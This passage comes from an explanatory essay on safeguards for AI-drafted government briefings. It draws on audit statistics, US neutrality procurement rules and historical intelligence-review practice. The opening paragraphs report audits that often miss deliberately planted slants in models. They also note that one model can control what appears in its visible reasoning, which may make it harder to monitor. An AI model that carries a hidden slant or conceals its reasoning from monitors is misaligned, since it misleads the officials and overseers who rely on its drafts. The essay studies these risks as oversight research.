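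The averages hide large differences between models and tools. In one of the models sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 using the best tools. That model was in the easiest group to audit, where the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time across all tools. In the hardest group it succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time, and hardly any tool helped. Nobody knows which group a real slanted model would resemble.

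A ministry should therefore not read too much into a clean audit. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden slant. If the audit would find one 58 per cent of the time and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5 per cent. If the detection rate is 22 per cent, the chance falls only to 8 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent also had the advantage of being told that there was something to find. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger auditor would probably do better.

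Auditors can detect slant in a model before it drafts any memos, but they can't detect slant that the ministry's own system prompt or files introduce later.

### Keeping the drafts

A provenance record can show at which stage a slant entered. Hopkins recommends that public bodies keep the original sources and the model's unedited draft, log who changed what, and link important statements to their source passages. Suppose the summer test is missing from the bridge memo. If it appears in the model's draft, a person cut it and the log will show who. If it doesn't, the reviewer can check the prompt, the system prompt and the list of documents the model received. The record must also identify the model version, since an update can suddenly change the drafts.

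A less obvious reason to log corrections, Hopkins argues, is that careful staff can hide how bad a tool is. Suppose a model drops important context from 20 drafts out of 100, and reviewers quietly restore it in 18. Only two errors remain in the finished files, so the tool looks 98 per cent reliable. Managers might then reduce the checking, and the number of errors in finished files could rise to 20. Public bodies should therefore count how often staff restore missing context, rewrite conclusions or reject a draft.

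A provenance record doesn't show whether a memo is fair, and it is useless if nobody reads it. It also leaves out anything officials ask a chatbot outside the official software. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not explain why a draft came out as it did. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in that reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

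### A slant too small to see in one memo

Suppose half of a country's old bridges should close. A fair drafter would recommend closure 50 per cent of the time, and a slightly slanted model would recommend it 55 per cent of the time. No single memo would look wrong, but ministers who followed every recommendation would close about 50 extra bridges over 1,000 decisions.

An auditor who read 100 memos couldn't reliably detect a slant that raised the share recommending closure from 50 to 55 per cent. A fair drafter, which would recommend closure half the time on average, would still recommend it 55 times or more in about 18 per cent of such samples by chance. The share varies less in larger samples. For a fair drafter, its standard deviation is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of memos, so it is 5 percentage points for 100 memos and 2.5 for 400.

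Auditors commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of accusing a fair drafter and want an 80 per cent chance of catching a slanted one. The gap of 5 points then has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, 1.96 to meet the first condition and 0.84 to meet the second. This gives

n ≈ (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 784

or nearly 800 memos. Even that assumes the auditor knows that 50 per cent is the right share, which in practice nobody does. If the auditor instead compares the model's memos with civil servants' memos on similar cases, both shares are uncertain, and the number rises to about 1,570 of each. Few ministries decide that many comparable questions, and they may well replace the model before they have collected enough memos.

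An auditor needs far fewer files if the model processes each old file twice, once with the detail being tested and once without, because the differences between bridges cancel out. Suppose that mentioning a minister's wish to close bridges moves 7 per cent of recommendations towards closure and 2 per cent away from it, a net shift of 5 percentage points. About 280 files would then be enough, and a model could draft both sets of memos in a day. But this method detects only a slant that depends on the detail the auditor changed. A model that favours closure whatever the minister wants would do so in both sets, and the auditor would need independent judgements of the same files to detect it.

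### The American rules on neutral AI

To deal with slant, Trump's order requires US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must put accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

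The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and purchasing, turned this into guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for a minimum set of documents, including a usage policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests such as paired prompts, and features that make a model cite its sources. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance to national security systems but does not require it. The guidance expires after two years. The Pentagon told its buyers on 20 October 2026 that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance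 on AI procurements*.

There is a good case for rules like these. A model that drafts for every department could spread an unelected developer's politics through the whole government. The order also applies only to what the government buys, so it doesn't restrict private users. Several of the disclosures would help auditors of any political view. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty would have improved most of the briefings on Iraq.

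The main objection is that the buyer gets to define neutrality. The order names only one ideology, and its description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A fair summary of research on whether employers discriminate might have to discuss both concepts, if only to report that some researchers doubt them. A developer afraid of losing federal contracts could train its model to avoid these concepts, and officials would then receive incomplete summaries because of the order.

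Later versions of the rules have softened this. OMB's guidance repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, went further in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause covers AI-enabled document tools, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements, and instead requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Contractors must also report, within seven days, changes that materially increase bias. But the government may test models for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government",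 and suspend a model at any time.

A trade coalition quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) objected that contractors who only operate someone else's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality. Because audits often miss a planted slant, no vendor could honestly guarantee it at present.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out two problems with enforcement. OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves, and agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation had joined others in warning OMB that xAI's Grok was not neutral, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The administration kept Grok on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. Grok 4 had scored 96 per cent on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, so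 xAI could have cited a good result on a reasonable test while critics cited outputs that the test didn't cover.

The government could answer part of the objection by publishing its tests. ACT (2026), a trade group for small technology companies, asked GSA to disclose how it would judge models against the principles. If GSA published its questions and the answers it marked as biased, outsiders could swap the political side in each one and see whether the grading changed.

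## Which safeguards have worked

The American rules on neutral AI are too new to have a track record, but governments have spent decades trying to keep human drafters honest. Their safeguards clearly exist, but it is much harder to show that any of them changed a briefing or a decision. An inquiry that finds a slant two years later may improve the next memo, but the minister will already have acted on the slanted one.

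### Written standards

After the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq assessment, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and required it to review papers against standards of good analysis. ODNI set these out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it issued in 2007 and rewrote in 2015.

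ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and say when a judgement has changed. It also contains the official scale of probability words, which would have ruled out the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" in 1961. But the directive does not define levels of confidence, as National Intelligence University (2024) points out, so two agencies can still mean different things by "moderate confidence".

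Each year, evaluators at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) grade a random sample of intelligence papers. Two graders separately score each paper from 0 to 3 on each standard and agree on a result, and a third reviews it (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*). By law, whoever runs these reviews may not take part in writing finished intelligence (U.S. Code, *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*).

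Bishop (2024) reports in *Benchmarking Best Practices* that ODNI's evaluators have given analysts steadily higher grades for compliance. These grades show that analysts follow the rules more closely, but they are weaker evidence that the analysts' papers are better. The evaluators don't grade the accuracy standard because accuracy is so hard to judge, so a paper could get full marks even if its forecast turned out wrong.

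The grades also depend on who gives them. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues trained 15 people with postgraduate experience in the humanities to use ODNI's scoring guide on 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, a single grader's reliability was 0.37, which is poor. Averaging three graders' scores raised it to 0.61, which is just about good. Working analysts might agree more often, though real reports are harder to judge.

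Parts of the system lapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) reports that new analysts at three military intelligence centres and US Cyber Command were not trained in the standards. Cyber Command's reviews of its papers were voluntary, and it had held none since March 2020.

ODNI's evaluators graded papers from 2020 on foreign interference in the American election and found no evidence of politicization. But ODNI's ombudsman looked at how officials had drafted and edited papers on the same subject, and found several cases. Both results can be right, because the evaluators saw only finished papers, and a paper can meet every standard even if somebody held it back for weeks.

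A paper can meet the standards and still mislead readers. Tucker (2008), who had run ODNI's standards office, presented the 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran as proof of what the standards could achieve. The estimate opened with the judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, which later evidence has largely supported. But a footnote defined "programme" to exclude Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which was continuing and could one day supply a bomb. Readers who skipped the footnote could easily think the danger had passed.

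Curlee argues that the directive binds analysts but not the leaders who bury or rewrite their work. In July 2026 the White House released a three-page CIA note about China and the 2020 election that had no date, author or description of its sources. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, conclude that the directive improved matters "modestly", mainly by making different agencies' papers easier to compare. The published evidence supports claiming about that much improvement.

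### Ombudsmen and staff surveys

The 2004 law also gave analysts an ombudsman for complaints about slanted work. *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (Zulauf, 2021) describes the best-known case. Zulauf, the ombudsman from 2018 to 2021, investigated the election papers after ombudsmen at three other agencies passed on complaints from analysts. Almost all of those analysts had first asked their own managers for help, without success.

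The inquiry found politicization by both leaders and analysts. The acting director of national intelligence delayed a memo on election threats for weeks, and the memo went through edits that appeared politically motivated. Some China analysts seemed reluctant to put their work forward because they disliked the policies it might support. CIA managers pressed officials to withdraw a memo that gave an alternative view of China's activities. Officials also received talking points that misstated the agencies' views, and Zulauf could not find anyone who admitted writing them.

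Zulauf told the director, John Ratcliffe, in person that Ratcliffe and other leaders had broken the law, and brought a signed resignation letter to the meeting. Ratcliffe let the report go to the Senate unchanged. Zulauf showed courage, but the episode tested the ombudsman's independence less than it seems, because the report also supported Ratcliffe's complaint that officials had suppressed dissenting views on China. A director might have reacted differently to a report that only criticised them.

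The report is dated 6 January 2021, two months after the election. ODNI then added lessons on politicization to its course for new analysts and began planning a seminar for senior staff. No published evidence shows whether either changed later papers.

Staff surveys could give an earlier warning because agencies run them every year. At Central Command in 2015, the survey pointed to senior managers, but two analysts had already complained, and their complaints started the investigation.

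Both safeguards depend on protection from the people they might embarrass. Under Directive 203 the ombudsman reports to ODNI's deputy director for mission integration. Curlee and Feinberg report that in summer 2026 the acting director of national intelligence, Bill Pulte, dismissed the head of the mission integration office and at least 21 career staff at the National Intelligence Council. ODNI had already announced in August 2025 that it would shrink by more than 40 per cent (ODNI 2025). Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* observes that the wider reorganisation didn't require a change in the law. Weakening the ombudsman didn't require one either.

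Curlee wants Congress to give the ombudsman direct access to its intelligence committees and protection against dismissal without notice. The law already requires the director to report to Congress every year on the complaints ombudsmen receive, including a list of the papers involved (U.S. Code). This makes complaints harder to suppress, if analysts still dare to make them.

### Inquiries after the event

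Inspectors general and parliamentary committees have produced the best accounts of slanted briefings because they can demand drafts and question witnesses. Nearly everything the public knows about the Bay of Pigs papers, the Iraq white paper and the Maccabi report comes from these accounts, which have also led to reforms, including the 2004 law.

Inspector general reviews arrive late. In 2020, when voters and officials needed a report on Russian interference in the election, the Department of Homeland Security edited and repeatedly delayed it. Its inspector general later found that the department had broken its own rules, and ClearanceJobs reports that the edits diluted the original.

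Inquiries also depend on whether investigators can see the records and keep their jobs. The White House withheld the president's daily briefs from the senators who investigated the Iraq intelligence. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's.

The table compares the cases by what exposed the problem and when.

| Case | What caught the problem | What failed | When it was caught |
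|---|---|---|---|
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | CIA inspector general and the Taylor inquiry | Review by the Joint Chiefs | After the landing |
| Team B, 1976 | Senate committee, then better data on Soviet forces | The competing team itself | Two years later and more |
| Iraq, 2002 to 2003 | Dissent notes, then UN inspectors | Editing of the public white paper | Before the invasion, without stopping it |
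| Central Command, 2014 to 2015 | Analysts' complaints | Editing by senior staff | During the campaign |
| Election intelligence, 2020 | Ombudsman | Grading of finished papers | After the election |
| Venezuela memo, 2025 | Analysts who kept their conclusion when asked to rethink it | Job protection for those in charge | After the proclamation |
| Maccabi report, 2025 | A leak, journalists and the Dutch police | Senior officers' approval of the report | After the match |
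| Chinese ship, 2026 | Officials who re-examined the report | Any review before it circulated | Just before the boarding |

The ship case is the only one in which a check is known to have stopped the action. That check, a second look at the source of the claim, was also the simplest. The table is not a fair sample, because a slant fixed in draft never becomes a scandal, so ordinary clearance may work far more often than these cases suggest. But the cases do show that senior approval is a weak safeguard when the approvers read only the finished paper.

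### Real and assigned dissenters

Unlike most inquiries, a dissent note can reach the reader before the decision. It depends on the dissenters having their own evidence and their own boss. In 2002 the State Department's analysts worked for the secretary of state and the nuclear experts worked for the energy secretary, so the CIA's director could not just remove their dissent. Brian Jones, who objected to the British dossier, did not have this protection.

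The wording of a dissent can still make it look weaker than it is. ODNI's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) recorded that the national intelligence officer for cyber thought China had taken some steps against Trump's re-election, while the majority disagreed. Ratcliffe complained that this gave the "false impression" that only one analyst held the minority view, according to The Washington Times (2021). A better dissent note would tell readers roughly how many analysts disagree and what they know about the subject.

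When nobody disagrees, a group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two others also favoured a low amount. In some groups, a fourth person argued for a high amount. Participants believed either that this person meant it or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were preprogrammed and identical in both cases.

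Real dissent led participants to think about both sides, while the devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more reasons for their original view. A second study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), found that a real dissenter also prompted more and better solutions than three versions of the devil's advocate role did. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending.

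George Ball, President Johnson's under secretary of state, opposed escalation in Vietnam and wrote long memos against it. Johnson's other advisers came to treat him as a devil's advocate, almost as if his dissent were an assigned role. This let them hear his objections, feel that they had been thorough and carry on.

An assigned critic is still better than none for some purposes. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that debated two opposing plans, though they took longer. The study did not compare either method with a sincere dissenter. Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's advocate unit since the surprise attack of 1973, but was still surprised by Hamas in October 2023.

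### Structured analytic techniques

American agencies also teach analysts step-by-step methods meant to counter bias. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. For Iraq's aluminium tubes, the table would have shown that the strong alloy suited both rockets and centrifuges and so favoured neither, while the exact match with the dimensions of a known rocket would have counted heavily in favour of rockets.

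It is a sensible procedure, but it did poorly in a trial. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared about 50 intelligence analysts from the same intake, some of whom had just learned the method. Those who used it estimated probabilities slightly less accurately than the others. The researchers were able to reduce the average error by 61 per cent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging several analysts' answers.

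That trial used a short artificial problem with all the evidence supplied. Real analysts may benefit more from having to think of another explanation. In a small pilot study published in 2016, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, found that intelligence papers using structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than papers that didn't. The researchers did not test whether those papers were more often right.

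Mandel and Tetlock argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies train analysts to avoid overconfidence without first checking whether they are overconfident. Some studies have found that analysts are underconfident. An analyst trained to be cautious might say 70 per cent when they should say 90, so the official learns less than the analyst knows. Agencies also pay little attention to random error, which they could reduce by averaging several people's judgements.

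### Team B and multiple advocacy

In 1976 outside advisers to President Ford believed that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, agreed to let three teams of outsiders study the same secret material as the agency's analysts and write rival assessments. Two teams assessed the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the state of Soviet air defences. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet strategic aims and became known as Team B.

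The organisers deliberately picked members for that team who took a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA did. The team made one fair criticism, that the CIA counted weapons carefully but too readily assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But its forecasts were often worse than the CIA's. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. When the team found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new system for detecting submarines, it suggested that one might already have been deployed in secret.

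Team B failed because of how it was set up. A competing team is useful when nobody knows in advance what it will conclude, but the Senate intelligence committee decided in 1978 that the choice of members had predetermined Team B's answer. Team B also argued that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat, whereas a CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's own estimates had overstated how fast Soviet forces were modernising. The question was too broad to settle, and nobody had the job of judging between the two papers. People who favoured higher military spending soon leaked the conclusions and quoted them for years. The two technical teams had narrower questions, caused much less trouble and seem to have been more useful.

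In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George argued that presidents should hear competing options from advisers who believe in them. This works only if the advisers have roughly equal information, staff and influence, if there is time to argue, and if the president takes part. George also wanted a neutral manager, who was not also an advocate, to strengthen the weaker side, bring in missing views and commission independent checks.

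Kennedy had most of this in October 1962 but little of it in April 1961, when critics of the Cuban landing had no staff to check the CIA's claims. Two cases with the same president prove little. Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth (1987) studied 19 crises since the Second World War and found that they tended to end worse when American leaders made more procedural mistakes, such as ignoring alternatives. The correlation was strong, at about 0.6. But easier crises may leave more time for good procedure, and historians who know that a decision ended badly may describe the meetings less kindly.

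Multiple advocacy is attractive because it acts before the decision is made, but it depends entirely on a decision-maker who wants to hear the argument. Johnson could have asked for Ball's case to get the same staff work as the case for bombing, but he didn't.

### Forecasts that somebody scores

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, partly because it no longer trusted President Nixon's budget figures. The office estimates what bills will cost before Congress votes and makes no policy recommendations. Congressional leaders appoint its director, whom the president can't dismiss. Most usefully, the CBO publishes studies of its own past errors. Its revenue forecasts have typically missed by about 5 per cent for the coming budget year and about 10 per cent five years further out.

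Those errors are not small, but everyone can see them and check whether they favour one party. Without such checks, governments' forecasts tend to be too optimistic. The economist Jeffrey Frankel (2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries and found that the budget balance was worse than forecast by an average of 0.2 per cent of national income one year ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. Chile, which takes key assumptions from panels of independent experts, largely avoided this bias.

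An official can still bypass an independent forecasting office. In September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, which had offered to prepare one. Borrowing costs jumped, and the government soon abandoned most of the plan. Parliament has since passed a law that requires an independent assessment of any major tax or spending package. Investors took the missing forecast itself as a warning, whereas a missing ultrasound test would not alert a transport minister.

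Intelligence forecasts are harder to score because many are vague. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. Riehle reports that it judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". The committee admitted that it had sometimes worded assessments so loosely that they could hardly be wrong. It had also missed the Berlin blockade and the invasion of South Korea, and a score based only on the forecasts it made would leave out those failures.

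More recent work shows that forecasts can be scored for accuracy. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* evaluated ten products based on open sources and found that events happened more often when the products had used stronger language about them. Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very good, if a little too cautious. Yet American agencies have never systematically measured how accurate their estimates are, according to *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, although they have spent 20 years grading how analysts write.

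### What would carry over to an AI drafter

Access to raw sources is the safeguard that carries over best to AI-written briefings. It stopped the ship operation, and it let the Dutch police contradict the Maccabi report as soon as journalists showed them the report. Software can make access easier by linking each sentence of a memo to the page it came from, but links help only if someone reads the linked pages. West Midlands Police had the official Dutch reports and still got the canal incident backwards.

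AI makes it much easier to get an independent second draft of a briefing. The lesson of Team B, the 1976 outside review of CIA estimates on the Soviet Union, is to choose the second drafter without regard to what it will conclude, and to give both drafters the same file and a narrow question. A second model from another company may share the first one's biases, so for big decisions a person should write one of the drafts. For routine papers, a ministry could get second drafts for a random sample.

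Recorded dissent is only partly effective as a safeguard for AI-written briefings. A model told to argue against closing the bridge is a devil's advocate, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that readers will find it easy to dismiss. It can still be good at finding facts in the file that support the other side, and those facts are relevant even if the model's dissent is not sincere. The ministry should then take those facts to people who would really object, such as the health officials worried about ambulances, and record what they say under their own names.

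Ombudsmen would lose their main source of information. Zulauf's inquiry began because analysts had seen what happened to their drafts and were angry about it. If a model writes the draft under a slanted instruction, no analyst may ever have seen a fairer version. A provenance record could partly replace those witnesses, and it could use a method Bishop describes, in which editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, labelled each edit with the analytic standard it served. An editor who changed "flee" to "leave" would have to choose a label, and so would an official who changed the model's standing instructions.

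Scoring forecasts against outcomes could work better for models than for people, because a model can make the same kind of forecast on hundreds of old files. The model must not have seen the outcomes in training. Suppose a model gives bridges an average chance of 70 per cent that their cracks will grow before the next survey, but cracks grow on only half of them. With 100 unrelated bridges, chance would typically move the observed share by about 5 points, so it would be unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points. The method won't work for the most important forecast, a 1 in 200 chance of serious failure, because a ministry would wait decades for enough failures. It also won't show whether a memo with accurate forecasts left out something important, such as a lorry ban.

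### Human oversight

Most official guidance on AI drafting relies on a person to check the result. The British government's AI playbook calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages". For *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025), Hart, Dickinson and colleagues interviewed 37 senior public servants in Australia and found wide agreement that policy work with AI needs "adequate human oversight". They also asked Copilot to check their report for errors. It found none, but the published version contains at least one garbled sentence.

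"Oversight" can mean almost anything from rereading the whole file to glancing at the first page. Helming and Marsh criticize many existing rules for this vagueness in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines that AlgorithmWatch published in 2026. They point out that a reviewer who looks only for false facts and obvious discrimination will miss a draft in which the chatbot has quietly chosen the goal. Asked for the best way to reduce traffic, a chatbot might recommend congestion charges because they are efficient, or public transport because it is fair, and either answer could pass a fact-check.

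Helming and Marsh propose that one named person own each piece of work in which a chatbot might affect the argument, and that another named person check it. The owner would keep a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what they accepted or doubted, and which other approaches they considered. The owner would also run a few paired-prompt tests, changing the audience or the source. If the record were missing, the paper would go back. In their worked example, an official lists the groups affected by traffic policy before opening a chatbot and marks everything added later, so the manager can distinguish the official's initial ideas from later ones.

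This is the best of the current guidance, because a manager could tell whether somebody had followed it. Nobody seems to have tested whether it produces fairer papers. The owner records their own conduct, and a tired official could fill in the record afterwards. Riehle reports a similar worry about Directive 203, that graders will tick boxes instead of judging quality. Helming and Marsh also want the checks done when officials are under pressure, which is when they are most likely to skip them.

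American intelligence agencies have a recent directive on AI as well. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* welcomes it but argues that the analytic standards themselves should require a record of the prompts, the data and the reasons for choosing a model. Such a record would help investigators, and it would also help readers if the finished paper included a line about it. The commanders preparing to board the Chinese ship apparently didn't get such a line.

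Naming a responsible person has not been enough by itself. The senior officers who approved the Maccabi report were identifiable. Being named makes officials check more carefully only if they have access to the file and time to read it. At two minutes a page, a 300-page file takes ten hours to read, so an official who approves five such memos in a day has not checked them against their sources. It would be more honest to have the checker sign a statement of what they looked at, such as "I compared the risk estimate and the list of options with the engineers' reports".

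The checker also has to know enough about bridges to notice a missing test. The Institute for Government warns that AI may make such people rarer, because junior officials have traditionally learned a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, which models now do quickly. It suggests reserving some of these tasks for junior officials while testing other ways to train them. If a ministry had its junior staff write one memo in ten without a model, it would lose a little time but get a steady supply of human drafts to compare with the model's.
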